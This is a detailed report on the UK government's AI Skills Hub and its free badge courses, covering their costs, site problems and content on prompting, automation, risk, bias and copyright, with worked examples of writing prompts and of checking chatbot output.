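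Prices varied widely. The catalogue included full university master's degrees, and Carmi and colleagues mention courses costing thousands of pounds. Such listings are fine on a site that began as a marketplace for training, but they conflict with the headline the government used to advertise it, "Free AI training for all". Pember pointed out that "within a few clicks users are asked to pay for some modules", and worried that this would shut out the people who most needed help. She also warned that the Hub could become "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses".

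McCann's coverage added to the confusion by stating that "all courses" were freely available to UK adults, which is true of the badge courses but not of everything on the Hub. Eastern Eye's *Government offers free AI training courses to UK workers* more carefully described the courses as "free and subsidised" and reported that fourteen of them offered a badge.

According to Hansard's *Employment* (2026), a peer from the minister's own party welcomed the Hub in the House of Lords on 13 July 2026, but asked whether the minister knew of reports that most of its courses charged fees and that some were "tied to particular products". The peer also wanted the minister to monitor the courses' quality with unions and education professionals.

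The minister agreed to "look at the quality of the courses that are available". She did not dispute the reports about fees or promise to act on them. She said companies were developing courses for their own workers and extending them to others, particularly in small and medium-sized firms. That is a fair description of part of AI Skills Boost, but it doesn't explain why visitors looking for free training should have to sort through so many paid courses.

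For now, learners who do not want to pay should choose from the courses with the blue badge. A request for card details suggests that a course is from the wider catalogue.

### Problems with the website

Content Design London reviewed the site in a public session on LinkedIn. Participants included people who design or write web pages for the BBC, Citizens Advice and the University of Manchester. They found at least ten faults on the AI Skills Boost page within three minutes. Several were matters of taste, such as the music on the video, but others could stop someone from choosing a course.

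The page did not answer obvious questions, such as what a visitor would learn and be able to do afterwards. It referred to "the 14 courses" in one place and "14 recommended courses" in another, so readers couldn't tell whether there were others the government did not recommend. Large purple phrases competed for attention with buttons and company logos, some of which looked like links.

The headings were also out of order, with a fourth-level heading at the top of the page. Blind people often use software that reads a page aloud and lets them jump from heading to heading, and a muddled order makes the page harder to navigate.

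Content Design London called the number of unmet accessibility needs "utterly shameful" but did not list them because it considered them too basic to need explaining. Kalam reported that PwC admitted the site did not fully meet accessibility standards. That admission is stronger evidence than the reviewers' anger. Without a list of the failures, though, it is hard to tell which disabled users could not use the Hub at all and which would only find it slow. Courses on the providers' own sites may be easier or harder to use than the Hub.

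These reviewers were all professionals looking for faults, and none of them watched ordinary learners try to sign up. Wade, who did sign up, called the process straightforward, but Wade's instructions send readers to a banner under a video, an odd place for the entry point to a national training programme.

The site linked to the "Skills & Training Gap Analysis" from the top of the page, but Kalam found that the tool was apparently closed to the public.

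The most damaging complaint was that the Hub advertised some courses that people could not complete and others that did not exist. The Telegraph reported this within days of the launch, according to EVinfo's summary of its story. Some courses were more than two decades old, and some required people to attend workshops in rural Canada. Carmi and colleagues describe similar problems, along with errors about UK law, but they write that the Hub "reportedly" had fake courses, so they may be relying on the same story.

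Neither account identifies a badge course among the unavailable or irrelevant ones, and somebody who went straight to the fourteen badge courses may never have come across those listings. But the Hub was originally meant to save people from searching the internet for suitable training, and it doesn't save UK learners much of that work if they have to sift out entries such as a workshop in rural Canada.

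### What the £4 million paid for

Many critics made some form of the complaint in Kalam's title. PwC had not written any of the courses, and Kalam thought the government had paid £4.1 million for links to other companies' websites. He was "fairly certain" the Salesforce course he looked at was older than the contract. He also thought a small British web company could have built a better site for less than 5% of the price (about £205,000).

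Content Design London's *The public deserves services that are useful, usable and safe* described the Hub as "a list of 14 links to courses that already existed", which isn't quite right. The catalogue had hundreds of other courses, whatever their quality, and Sage says AI Fundamentals for Business was created as part of the Hub. But many learners only want one of the fourteen, and the single page of fourteen links that the agency suggested would probably have served them better than the site they got.

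The government's answer is that the money paid for more than a website. In her April answer on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd listed what the £4 million covered:

- building and maintaining the Hub
- engagement and research to guide the choice of courses
- outreach to encourage people to use it, and gathering feedback to improve it
- support for businesses in training staff and adopting AI

This weakens Kalam's comparison, because his 5% would have paid for only the first item, and perhaps not the years of maintenance. The plan from the start was also to link to other providers, and writing new courses would have cost more.

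Lloyd did not give a breakdown, however, so nobody outside the government and PwC can say whether the website cost £200,000 or £3 million, or whether either price would have been good value. Critics can also use her list to make a better argument than the one about links. If part of the money paid for research into which courses to include, someone should have noticed that some of them didn't exist.

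There is little sign of repairs since then. Lloyd said the contract pays for feedback and improvement, but did not describe any changes to the site. In July the minister promised to look at the quality of courses three months later. The business department cited AI Skills Boost on 1 December, but did not announce a redesign of the Hub or a clear-out of the catalogue. PwC may have removed dead links and fixed faults without announcing it, as website owners often do, so learners may now find the site in better order than the reviewers did.

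## What the courses teach about prompts, drafting and routine tasks

The courses vary as much in content as in length. Enterprise Nation (2026), a network for small businesses that became a partner in AI Skills Boost in June, describes the training as help with drafting emails, summarising meeting notes, proofreading and automating routine tasks. This description fits Sage's courses fairly well. Google's and Accenture's courses look more like introductions to AI as a subject, and their published outlines don't require learners to write a prompt.

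### What the providers publish

Sage publishes the most detail about its teaching. Anyone can read the full text of *AI Fundamentals for Business*, and *AI Basics in 30 Days* has a day-by-day outline. There is less public information about the teaching in the other four courses named in launch coverage.

Google's *Introduction to Generative AI* takes 45 minutes and has the same title as the course on the Hub. On another version of the page, Google lists four objectives: to define generative AI, explain how it works, describe the types of model and describe their applications. The course also introduces Google's tools for building AI apps, which few office workers will need. Google Cloud offers it on the training site Coursera as nine videos, one reading and four assignments. The Coursera page lists prompt engineering (writing good prompts) among the tools people will learn, but Google doesn't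 mention it in its four objectives.

Accenture's *Digital Skills* course on AI takes two hours a week for three weeks. Learners spend the first week on what AI is and where it came from, the second on how it affects industries and the third on the future of work. They finish by writing an action plan for their own skills. Of the eight learning outcomes, the closest to an office task is explaining "the relationship between AI and Automation". The introductory video cites 75 million jobs lost and 133 million created, figures that appear to come from a 2018 World Economic Forum forecast for the years up to 2022. Accenture set 5 November 2026 as the date for withdrawing the course from FutureLearn, which hosts it, so new learners probably can't enrol there any more. People who enrolled in time have twelve months to finish.

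Founderz publishes seven module titles for the Microsoft course but not the lessons. One module is a hands-on introduction to prompting and another covers AI agents and automation. The rest are about AI's history, business transformation, innovation culture, cybersecurity and ethics. If the modules are equally long, the prompting module takes about 14 minutes in the shorter version of the course and about 26 in the longer one.

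IBM's teaching is the hardest to judge. In June, IBM said the entry levels of its new SkillsBuild pathway introduce large language models, prompt engineering and ethics. The announcement did not mention "Getting started with AI", IBM's course on the Hub at launch, so the course and the pathway may have different lessons.

The Google and Accenture courses very probably carry the badge, but neither Google's objectives nor Accenture's syllabus mentions automating tasks or adjusting an AI tool, which are among the six skills. The lessons may cover more than the outlines suggest, or Skills England may have counted a passing mention as coverage. The first explanation seems more likely for Google, which publishes only a few lines about its course. Accenture's syllabus is detailed enough that it would probably list a lesson on writing prompts.

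### Writing a prompt

A useful prompt usually contains four kinds of information:

1. **The task.** Say what the AI tool should produce, such as an email, a summary or a list of ideas.
2. **The context.** Give the facts it needs and can't know, such as dates, prices and what has already happened.
3. **The audience.** Say who will read the result and what they already know.
4. **The format.** Set the length, the layout and the tone.

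The next step is to read the result and ask for specific changes. People often skip this step or start again with a new prompt, though it is usually quicker to say what is wrong with the first answer.

*AI Fundamentals for Business* divides the prompt a little differently, into "pre-positioning" (the role the chatbot should play), actions, format and data. Audience is not a separate part, but it appears in the examples, one of which tells ChatGPT to assume that the reader is a professional businessperson. The difference hardly matters, since both lists help people include details they would otherwise leave out.

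The first example in the course is a trip from Birmingham to Swindon in an electric car. The instructor tells Gemini, Google's chatbot, the car's model and remaining range, the arrival time, the preferred motorway and the standard of hotel. A single prompt replaces separate searches for a route, a charging point and somewhere to stay. The example demonstrates context well, but the answer is unreliable. Gemini suggests charging at Hungerford, "just off the M5 at J14", but Hungerford is on the M4, and a driver from Birmingham would have to go past Swindon to reach it. The course advises people to check the answer, for instance whether the hotel has rooms, but doesn't mention this mistake.

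Later the course teaches learners to put square brackets round the parts of a prompt that will change each time, so that a colleague can see what to replace. They also learn to mark where the instructions end and the pasted material begins, so that the chatbot doesn't treat a line in the material as a command.

The exercises are probably more useful than the explanations. In one, learners have to improve two weak prompts. The first is a request for the top three risks in a warehouse with forklift trucks and heavy boxes, and the second is for the key points of data protection law for UK businesses. Neither specifies who will read the answer or how long it should be. But the course gives no model answers, so beginners have to judge their improvements alone.

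### Drafting in stages

In its longest example, *AI Fundamentals for Business* uses three prompts to have ChatGPT write a sales presentation for an invented office-cleaning firm that wants to win a law firm as a client.

In the first prompt, the user gives ChatGPT the role of an experienced salesperson, describes the cleaning firm and asks only for an outline. ChatGPT returns an outline of nine slides. In the second, the user adds points missing from the outline, including the law firm's interest in local sustainability. In the third, the user asks for the text of each slide in a warm tone and specifies that ChatGPT should write the presentation itself, not a script for the presenter.

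Working in this order saves effort, because a missing argument is easier to add to an outline than to nine finished slides. The last instruction in the third prompt is also worth copying. Someone probably added it after getting a script they didn't want, and people often arrive at good prompts by making such corrections.

Learners then try related tasks themselves, asking a chatbot for improvements to an existing presentation, an outline for a team-building event and a LinkedIn article based on the slides. The presentation and article tasks are rewriting, which is often a safer use of a chatbot than writing from scratch because the person already has the facts on the page.

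*AI Basics in 30 Days* spreads drafting over many short lessons. On day 5, learners turn rough ideas into a clear description of what they sell. They draft social media posts and a newsletter on day 10 and adapt one piece of writing for several formats on day 11. Later they write follow-up messages to customers and replies to common objections. A learner who did all of this would get much more drafting practice than in the shorter course, but nearly all of it would be in marketing and sales.

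### An example: one email from start to finish

The example below is an illustration written for this purpose and does not come from any of the courses.

Someone at a small furniture shop has to tell a customer that her desk will be late. The obvious request is "Write an email to a customer about a late delivery." A chatbot would return a polite apology with gaps for the name and date. It might also blame "unforeseen circumstances", because nobody has told it the reason. A better prompt supplies the facts:

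> Write an email to a customer, Ms Hughes, saying her oak desk will be late. It was due on Thursday 10 December. The workshop found a crack in the top and is making a new one, so it should arrive on Thursday 17 December. She works from home and has already rung once to check the date. She can wait or cancel for a full refund. Keep it under 100 words, friendly but not gushing, with a subject line.

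This might produce the following draft:

> **Subject: An update on your oak desk**
>
> Dear Ms Hughes,
>
> I'm so sorry, but your oak desk won't be with you on Thursday 10 December as planned. Our workshop found a crack in the top and is making you a new one. Your desk will arrive on Thursday 17 December.
>
> I know you need it for working from home, and I really appreciate your patience. If you'd rather not wait, we can cancel the order and give you a full refund.
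>
> Kind regards

The draft is usable but has a small, important error. The prompt said that the desk "should" arrive on the 17th, and the draft says that it "will", which turns an estimate into a promise. The subject line also hides the news, and Ms Hughes may not feel patient. So the next instruction is to put the new date in the subject line, say "we expect", drop the thanks for her patience and tell her how to cancel. The revised email reads:

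> **Subject: Your oak desk: now expected Thursday 17 December**
>
> Dear Ms Hughes,
>
> I'm sorry, but your oak desk is going to be a week late. We now expect to deliver it on Thursday 17 December, because our workshop found a crack in the top and is making you a new one.
>
> If you'd rather not wait, just reply to this email and we'll cancel the order and refund you in full.
>
> Kind regards

The prompt is longer than the finished email. Someone who writes easily could have written the email just as fast without AI, though a person who struggles with tone or writes in a second language might still find AI very helpful. Most people save time later, when the shop has another late delivery and they only need to change the names, dates and reason.

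*AI Fundamentals for Business* makes a similar point with its "playbook", a shared document in which a team keeps its best prompts. Each page records what the prompt does, the systems and data it needs, the prompt itself, an example of the output, when to use it and when not to, and a rating out of five stars. The course suggests including a prompt for answering customers' emails in a consistent tone. Day 4 of *AI Basics in 30 Days* also covers reusable prompts. Someone has to maintain a playbook, and the star ratings may be of little use in a firm with three employees, but a playbook is cheap and doesn't depend on any one product.

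### Summarising and organising information

The most detailed prompt in *AI Fundamentals for Business* sorts a to-do list using the Eisenhower matrix, which divides tasks by urgency and importance. The prompt defines urgent tasks as those with deadlines or target dates, and important tasks as including work with other people, product development and sales. Without these definitions, the chatbot would have to guess what matters to the business.

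ChatGPT then has to return each task with a tick box, a priority, an estimate of the time in minutes and, where possible, a prompt for starting the work. The time estimates are the weakest part. A task such as "do the accounts" could mean ten receipts or a year's worth, so the learner should treat them as guesses. Near the end, the instructor suggests photographing a handwritten list and asking the chatbot to transcribe or translate it.

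Meeting notes are a more common case, and Enterprise Nation mentions them as a typical use of the training, but Sage's text has no example. The same method works:

1. Say what the summary is for, such as telling an absent colleague what to do next.
2. Ask for decisions, actions, names and deadlines separately.
3. Tell the chatbot to mark anything unclear instead of guessing.
4. Paste in the notes after a line that shows where they begin.
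5. Compare every name and date with the original before sending the summary.

The third step matters because rough notes often don't record who agreed to do each task, and a table with a name in every row may hide those gaps.

*AI Basics in 30 Days* includes several organising tasks, though none explicitly mentions meeting notes. Learners collect customers' common questions on day 6 and write a weekly admin checklist on day 20. On day 29 they use AI to analyse a week's business data and decide what to do first.

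### Automating a task without code

The simplest automation is a repeating calendar reminder, which takes about a minute to set up. More advanced tools, which need little or no programming, let people connect programs with rules of the form "when this happens, do that".

A shop that wants to chase unpaid invoices could set up such a rule like this:

1. Choose the event that starts the rule, such as an invoice passing its due date.
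2. Add a condition, so that the rule applies only if the customer hasn't paid.
3. Choose the action, such as preparing a reminder email.
4. Insert the details that change, including the name, amount and invoice number.
5. Test the rule with the shop's own email address.
6. Have it save drafts for a week or two before letting it send anything.

A chatbot can write the reminder or explain how to set up the rule, but the rule does the repetitive work. People new to automation often get the condition wrong. For example, if nobody records payments until Friday, the rule will send reminders to customers who paid on Monday.

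*AI Basics in 30 Days* prepares learners quite well for its automation lesson on day 18. They list their repetitive tasks on day 15, choose three on day 16 and use AI to complete one on day 17. On day 21, they check how much time they have saved. But Sage describes the automation lesson as a chance to "explore" tools and learn how simple rules can help, so learners may not build a working rule. The lesson is also the only one on automation software in a course of five hours or more.

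*AI Fundamentals for Business* mentions that people can combine AI tools with email and digital calendars, but it does not teach automation.

Sage itself sees value in automating routine tasks. Its guide to AI Skills Boost describes Tyne Chease, a food business that automated part of its invoice chasing with Sage's AI. The firm reportedly got paid up to seven days faster and saved about 14 hours of admin a week. This success story comes from the company that sells the software, and other small firms shouldn't expect the same result. But it suggests that a small firm might gain more from automating one dull task than from writing better prompts, and the short course teaches only the latter.

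### Adjusting tone and privacy

People can change a chatbot's tone for one conversation by describing the tone they want in the prompt. They can also save an instruction in the settings, such as "use British spelling and short sentences", which applies to later conversations as well. Saving an instruction reduces typing, but people who forget about it may not understand why a formal letter sounds chatty.

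Sage's courses teach learners to describe the tone they want. The presentation exercise specifies writing that is "warm, resonating, caring", and day 8 of the longer course covers defining an audience and tone. Those three adjectives can be interpreted in many ways, and a short sample of the firm's own writing would usually give the chatbot more information about the intended style.

*AI Fundamentals for Business* covers privacy settings in a single paragraph. It warns that a provider may use what people type to develop future versions of the AI, and advises learners to opt out of services that let the provider keep or see company or personal data. It doesn't explain where to find the setting. That's understandable, because menus differ between products and often change, but a beginner is likely to agree with the advice and not act on it. Most chatbots have a data or privacy settings page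 with a switch that controls whether the company may use conversations for training. Employees should first ask which account they are meant to use, since a work account may have different terms from a personal one.

### A short course and a long one compared

Sage makes two courses and connects both with the badge, which makes them useful to compare. The text of *AI Fundamentals for Business*, excluding the exercises and quiz, is about 2,500 words, or a little over ten minutes' reading. *AI Basics in 30 Days* takes at least five hours.

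| Benchmark skill | *AI Fundamentals for Business* | *AI Basics in 30 Days* |
|---|---|---|
| Writing clear instructions | Practised, with a four-part structure and two prompts to improve | Taught on days 3 and 4, then used throughout |
| Using AI for routine tasks | Practised on presentations and a to-do list | Practised in most lessons |
| Using simple automation software | Missing | One lesson, perhaps without practice |
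| Adjusting how a tool works | Tone practised in prompts; privacy settings only mentioned | Tone on day 8; settings not listed |
| Understanding risks | Mentioned briefly: accuracy, bias and data | One lesson, on day 2 |
| Analysing information | Checking mentioned; no work on patterns or trends | Profit on day 27 and weekly data on day 29; checking not listed |

The short course teaches prompts better than its length suggests. A person who did every exercise would learn to write a decent prompt and improve the result, which is what many people want from a first lesson. Most of the extra hours in the longer course apply the same skill to different business tasks. The skill may well take that long to become a habit, but much of the new material is about running a business, not AI.

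The missing automation lesson is harder to excuse, because a badge course has to cover all six skills. Sage may have more material than the published text, since *AI in Business*, its overview of the academy's courses, says learners on the short course will "understand the five key approaches to using AI at work", and the text contains no such list. Still, someone who read the whole text, did the exercises and took the quiz would have learned nothing about setting up a reminder, and could reasonably think they had finished the course.

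Even the longer course's outline lists only one lesson on safety, near the start, and none of the later titles mentions checking what the AI has produced. Sage may cover checking within the lessons on drafts and weekly data, where it would be most useful.

### Courses that teach their maker's own product

Sage's short course uses ChatGPT and Gemini and doesn't recommend any Sage products. Learners practise writing clear requests in plain English, which work in almost any chatbot.

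Other companies are more inclined to teach their own products. Seven of the eleven instructors on the Microsoft and Founderz course work for Microsoft, and three of the eleven have Copilot in their job titles. But the course's module titles are general, so it's hard to tell how much of the practice uses Copilot. IBM's entry-level topics are also general, but its later levels use watsonx, its business AI platform, for simulations.

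Two other partners offer clearer examples, though neither course is confirmed as a badge course. Salesforce's *AI Fluency Fundamentals* takes about 40 minutes. It lists critical thinking and AI ethics among its skills, and its product as Agentforce, the company's system for building agents. SAS's *AI Foundations Knowledge Badge* includes an open-book quiz on responsible AI. Part of the quiz covers how SAS's own technologies deal with problems such as bias, which is of little use to someone whose employer doesn't use SAS.

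Explaining a task, supplying facts and asking for a revision work with nearly every AI product. Someone who has found the privacy switch in one product knows that others probably have one, but has to look for it again. Instructions for building an agent in Agentforce are of little use to people whose employer has bought a different product.

Product training can still be the best choice for staff who already have the product. In *AI skills at work*, a post on Skills England's blog, Slater (2026) describes an organisation that brought in an AI tool for complex regulatory submissions and built its training around it. Staff trained on real projects with continuing help from the provider, and learned to interpret and check the output. Slater reports immediate practical value but gives no figure. A general course can't offer practice on a firm's own documents, but it can better prepare people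 for when their employer changes software.

### What still applies now that AI agents do longer tasks

*AI Fundamentals for Business* seems to be older than the Hub, which opened in June 2025. The text calls Gemini "previously Bard", a name Google dropped in February 2024, and cites a 2023 report to support its case for AI. Sage says it created the course as part of the Hub, but it may have adapted an earlier lesson. The instructor, who runs a company called unfold:ai, describes the course as a "masterclass".

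Some of its advice is already dated. Learners copy text from ChatGPT into PowerPoint and add a template there, although several chatbots can now produce the slide file. The tips on symbols and line breaks matter less now because newer models are much better at understanding loosely written requests. Giving the chatbot a role is still a quick way to set the tone, but it is no substitute for supplying the facts.

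The bigger change is that agents can now carry out long tasks in many steps, using other programs. The courses have only partly caught up. *Free AI training for all adults* (Marjoribanks, 2026), a guide for accountants, lists using agents among the topics on offer, and Founderz has a module on them. The 30-day course has no lesson on agents. In the short course, the instructor says only that AI may make the hotel booking itself "in the future", and that a well-structured prompt is easier to turn into instructions for a bot.

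That second remark has held up well. An agent needs the same information as a chatbot, and leaving something out does more harm because the agent may act on its guess. The skill of stating the purpose, the facts and the form of a good result will probably outlast every product in these courses. The same goes for choosing which tasks to hand over, which learners practise on days 15 and 16 of the 30-day course. *New learning*, Sage's notice for a similar course called AI Literacy Fundamentals, says the course will explain where AI adds value and where it doesn't. Being able to judge that should stay useful too, even if the answers change from year to year.

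The late desk example shows what people would need to learn next. With access to the shop's email and orders, an agent could read the workshop's message, find every affected customer, write to them all and issue refunds. The shop would have to decide which records the agent may open, how much it may refund and when it must stop and ask. The shop would also need to catch the change from "should" to "will" before twenty customers received a promise. Apart from Founderz's module on agents, whose lessons aren't public, none of the badge course outlines includes setting such limits.

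## What the courses teach about risk, mistakes and judgement

Two of the benchmark's six skills concern responsible use, so risk should take up a good part of every badge course. The published outlines suggest that courses often give it much less space. Founderz gives it the most, with one of the seven modules in its Microsoft course on cybersecurity and another on ethics and accountability. If the modules are equally long, those two take up nearly half an hour of the 100-minute version. Sage's 30-day course has one safety lesson of 10 to 15 minutes, and Google's four objectives don't mention risk. Accenture says it will cover "the ethics of responsible AI", but none of its eight learning outcomes concerns accuracy, bias or data.

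The lessons may cover more than the outlines show. Marjoribanks lists risks and ethical implications among the topics on offer, and ICAEW (2026), an accountancy body that has joined AI Skills Boost as a partner, says the courses cover "safe and responsible use". Neither explains what the courses tell people to do. ICAEW also rewords the benchmark's six skills. In the benchmark, "analysing information" includes checking AI output for errors, but ICAEW's version is "analyse data using AI tools", so a trainer working from ICAEW's list could leave out checking.

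### Answers that sound right and are wrong

A chatbot's language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in the writing it learned from. Likely sentences are often true, but some are false, and the false ones are just as fluent. Newer chatbots can search the web and make fewer mistakes, so people see fewer errors and may stop looking for them.

Skills England's benchmark includes checking, and Sage's short course tells people to check but doesn't show anyone finding a mistake. The Hungerford error in the course's own example would have made a good exercise.

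In its notice for another course, *Build your AI confidence with AI Literacy Fundamentals*, Sage promises prompts that "deliver reliable, high‑quality results". A clear prompt is less ambiguous, but the chatbot can still give a false answer. A learner who thinks good prompting makes the results reliable has less reason to check them.

### Checking one paragraph

None of the published outlines shows how to check a piece of writing from start to finish. The following example is an illustration and does not come from a course. An office manager asks a chatbot for a paragraph about the government's AI training for the staff newsletter, and gets this:

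The government's AI Skills Hub offers free AI courses to every adult in the UK. Each takes less than 20 minutes and leads to an AI foundations badge. Skills England found that people with the badge save four hours a week. The courses are well suited to older colleagues, who often struggle with technology.

It reads well and could go straight into the newsletter. To check it, the manager should:

1. Mark every name, number and factual claim.
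2. Find the original source for each one, not another article that repeats it.
3. Compare the exact wording, especially words such as "each", "every" and "will".
4. Delete anything that has no source.
5. Read the paragraph again for anything unfair or missing.

| Claim | What the manager finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The Hub has free courses for every adult | The UK government press release confirms it, but Patel found that about 60% of the listed courses charge a fee | Keep, with a warning about fees |
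| Each course takes less than 20 minutes | The press release has "as little as under 20 minutes" | Correct |
| Each course leads to a badge | Only "a selection" of the courses does | Correct |
| People with the badge save four hours a week | The benchmark contains no such finding, and the chatbot can't supply a working link | Delete |
| Older colleagues often struggle with technology | No source could make this a fair thing to tell the whole staff | Delete |

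The corrected version is shorter:

Every adult in the UK can take a free course in basic AI skills through the government's AI Skills Hub. Many courses on the site charge a fee, but those with the blue AI Skills Boost badge are free, and the shortest takes about 20 minutes.

Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" would not have achieved the same thing, because chatbots sometimes repeat a wrong answer or retract a correct one. Asking for links is better, as long as someone opens them and reads the relevant lines.

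The check might take ten minutes, which is a lot for a paragraph of about 50 words. The manager would have saved time by reading the press release first, pasting in the relevant part and asking for a summary of that. The manager would still have had to check the summary, but only against one page.

### Bias

The remark about older colleagues is an example of bias. Chatbots learn from human writing, including its assumptions about age, sex and race, and can repeat those assumptions. The bias is easy to spot in a newsletter but much harder to see when a chatbot ranks forty job applications, because each ranking may look reasonable on its own.

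Sage's short course mentions bias only briefly. Founderz may cover it in its ethics module, and Accenture in its responsible AI material, but neither course outline uses the word.

*Understanding AI Ethics*, a separate page from Government Digital and Data that lists free courses, describes the subject much more fully. It includes bias, fairness, transparency and misuse, and also refers to the law, data protection and security. Someone whose badge course dealt only with wrong answers could go there next.

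A simple test for bias is to send the same request twice and change only one detail, such as the applicant's name or age. A chatbot's answers vary even when the request stays the same, so a single difference proves little, and the test is worth repeating several times. Even then, a small test can miss a real bias. A beginner shouldn't let a chatbot decide whom to interview, promote or discipline.

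### Confidential and personal information

Sage's advice to opt out of data sharing is sound, but people can easily misunderstand the usual privacy switch. It stops the company from using their text to train its AI. The company still receives the text and may store it for a while, so the switch doesn't make it safe to paste in a patient's notes or an unpublished contract.

It is safer not to send the information at all. In the earlier example, the prompt about Ms Hughes's late desk included her name and the fact that she works from home. It would have worked just as well with "a customer", and the shop could have added her name afterwards. Removing a name isn't always enough, since a job title and a small town may identify someone. Under UK data protection law, the employer remains responsible for customers' personal data. An employee who isn't sure should ask which tools the firm allows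 before typing anything in.

The Founderz course may have more on this in its cybersecurity module, "Balancing Opportunity and Risk". One of the course's instructors is a Microsoft security sales director, who presumably knows the subject well but whose job is to sell security products. Accenture's course opens with "staying safe online", though the syllabus doesn't connect online safety with what people type into a chatbot.

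### Copyright and the "fair use" module

Copyright is the largest gap. None of the badge courses' published outlines mentions it, yet people who use chatbots at work soon run into copyright questions, for instance when they paste in a newspaper article or ask for a picture in a living artist's style. On launch day the Hub listed a course on copyright, but it taught American law.

The course was a one-hour module by VinciWorks, a London e-learning company. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns against AI companies' use of creative work without permission, noticed it early on Wednesday 28 January 2026. Lovelace reported the rest of the day's events in *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub*.

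The module introduced "fair use" as a legal doctrine that allows limited copying without permission for "purposes such as criticism, commentary, parody, or education". It also taught that AI models "may generate content that falls within the realm of fair use". A pop-up listed the four factors that courts consider: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. All of this describes US law, but the module didn't tell learners that.

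British law has "fair dealing" instead, and the difference matters in practice. In the United States, the purposes named in the law are examples, and a court can accept a use that nobody had thought of when Congress wrote it. In the UK, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 limits fair dealing to particular purposes:

- private study and non-commercial research
- criticism, review and quotation
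- reporting current events, though not with other people's photographs
- caricature, parody and pastiche
- illustrating a point in non-commercial teaching

The use must also be fair, and the user usually has to credit the author. British and American judges consider some of the same factors when assessing fairness, such as how much of the work someone has copied and whether the copy competes with the original. But in Britain, a use that doesn't fit a permitted purpose fails even if it is fair.

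Suppose an employee copies a competitor's market report into a chatbot to produce a briefing for the sales team. After taking the VinciWorks module, she might apply the four factors and decide that an internal summary does little harm to the report's sales. In the UK she would probably need permission or a licence, because the research exception doesn't cover commercial research, which includes research for a business. The module's reference to "education" could mislead a training company in the same way.

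That afternoon, Lovelace asked DSIT why a course for UK adults referred to fair use. The course's page disappeared from the Hub shortly afterwards. Lovelace also contacted VinciWorks, whose head of marketing, Shmuli Goldberg, replied that the company was "not associated with the AI Skills Hub in any way". He said it had no contract with the site and that nobody had consulted it before the Hub posted and linked to its material. Goldberg said VinciWorks had written the module for a global audience, but accepted that the wording could have been clearer that fair use was American. He said the company had now corrected it.

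DSIT replied that evening that it took the accuracy of the Hub's content "seriously" and had "temporarily removed" the course while reviewing it "in line with our framework". Lovelace had also asked whether DSIT or PwC was responsible for the Hub, whether DSIT had reviewed any of the content before the launch and what it would say to VinciWorks, but DSIT did not answer these questions in its statement.

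Critics made more of the permission issue than the evidence supports. Lovelace wrote that somebody had infringed VinciWorks' rights, and *Skills, shills and poison pills*, a comment piece from Glide Publishing Platform, which makes software for publishers, called the module "lifted". But anyone can open a free trial of the module on VinciWorks' site by filling in a form, and linking to a public page doesn't normally infringe copyright in the UK. The Hub's description did share a phrase with VinciWorks' course page, *AI and Intellectual Property*, so someone probably copied at least that phrase. Listing a company's course on a government site without asking was careless, but it may well have been lawful.

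VinciWorks's one-hour module on intellectual property was almost certainly not a badge course. Skills England assessed courses chosen from the programme's industry partners, but VinciWorks was not a partner and didn't know that the Hub had listed its work. The module could hardly have covered automation and prompt writing as well in an hour. VinciWorks also doesn't issue certificates for the free trial. Carmi and colleagues treat the Hub's errors about UK law as a problem with the wider catalogue, separate from the fourteen foundation courses.

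So the case is evidence that the catalogue was poorly checked, but it doesn't show that the badge courses teach bad law. Newton-Rex told Lovelace that this was the only course on the Hub that mentioned intellectual property concerns. If he was right, its removal left learners on the Hub with no teaching on copyright, which is perhaps more worrying for them than the poor checking.

Learners can get more practical help from a college's rules. LSI's *Academic Copyright and Use of Learning Materials Policy* lists entering material into an AI service as a use of that material, alongside photocopying and emailing it. LSI also warns that the legal position can change with the purpose or audience. For example, a student's private notes may become a problem when the student turns them into a public presentation.

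### When not to use AI

Under the benchmark, people should learn when to rely on AI, which implies that they should sometimes decide not to. Sage's 30-day course has a lesson on choosing tasks for AI, but its outline lists no lesson on which tasks to do without it.

A beginner can judge many uses of AI by asking how bad a mistake would be and whether they would notice it. A clumsy birthday message is harmless and easy to spot. A wrong dose in a care plan could injure someone, and the care assistant may not know enough to notice it. People should generally avoid using AI for work they couldn't check themselves, unless someone who can check it will do so.

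Some writing is also valued mainly for the effort the writer puts into it. A manager's letter to a bereaved colleague may be accurate and well phrased but still cause offence if the colleague finds out that a chatbot wrote it.

### The dispute over what basic AI training should cover

Critics of the programme disagree with the government about both the time spent on risk and what people need to learn.

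Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research made the mildest criticism. Capital FM reported that she wanted workers to have help with judgement, critical thinking, leadership, physical skills and the confidence to use AI safely. She objected to relying on short technical courses "alone", so her criticism is compatible with supporting the courses.

The published outlines largely support her view. People develop judgement by making decisions and finding out which ones were wrong, and few of the courses seem to offer that. Accenture includes case studies and tasks that ask learners to reflect on their own work, though these are mostly about careers. Founderz has an optional "final challenge" in which people work together on AI solutions to business problems, which sounds like the best chance to practise judgement in any of the named courses.

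Carmi and colleagues go much further in Tech Policy Press, arguing that the courses train people to be "better workers and better consumers" and leave out people's rights, how to negotiate over the use of AI and whether to use it at all. They want room for people to be "resisters or avoiders", and for learners to consider AI's effects on society and the environment. They also want local and community organisations to do more of the teaching.

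All five also signed Computer Weekly's *The UK government’s AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, along with five other people. Its main complaint is dependence on American technology companies. The article cites Microsoft's admission that US authorities can compel access to data held by American cloud providers, wherever the data is. It also describes a long campaign for public AI literacy, which the government's own AI Council called for in 2021 and specialists called for again in an open letter in July 2025. According to the article, two departments agreed to discuss the letter and then withdrew the offer.

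These two articles make one group's case. Tania Duarte, who co-wrote both, founded We and AI, a non-profit that works on AI literacy and could benefit if the government moved money towards independent teaching. The group is also careless with some of its evidence. The Tech Policy Press article says 84% of the public fear that the government will put its partnerships with big technology companies before the public interest when it regulates AI. The Computer Weekly article says 84% "feel disenfranchised and excluded from AI decision-making", which looks like a loose account of the same finding.

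The government doesn't seem to have answered these critics directly, but it made its case at the launch. Liz Kendall wanted to give people "the skills and confidence they need", which she believed would put "power and control into their hands". Tina McKenzie of the Federation of Small Businesses said that 46% of small firms lacked the skills or knowledge to use AI well. Sage's chief executive, Steve Hare, said his company's course taught people to use AI responsibly. Smith listed understanding risks first among the benchmark's skills, and called AI Skills Boost the first of a series of new products. On this view, people learn the basics now and can go on to harder questions later.

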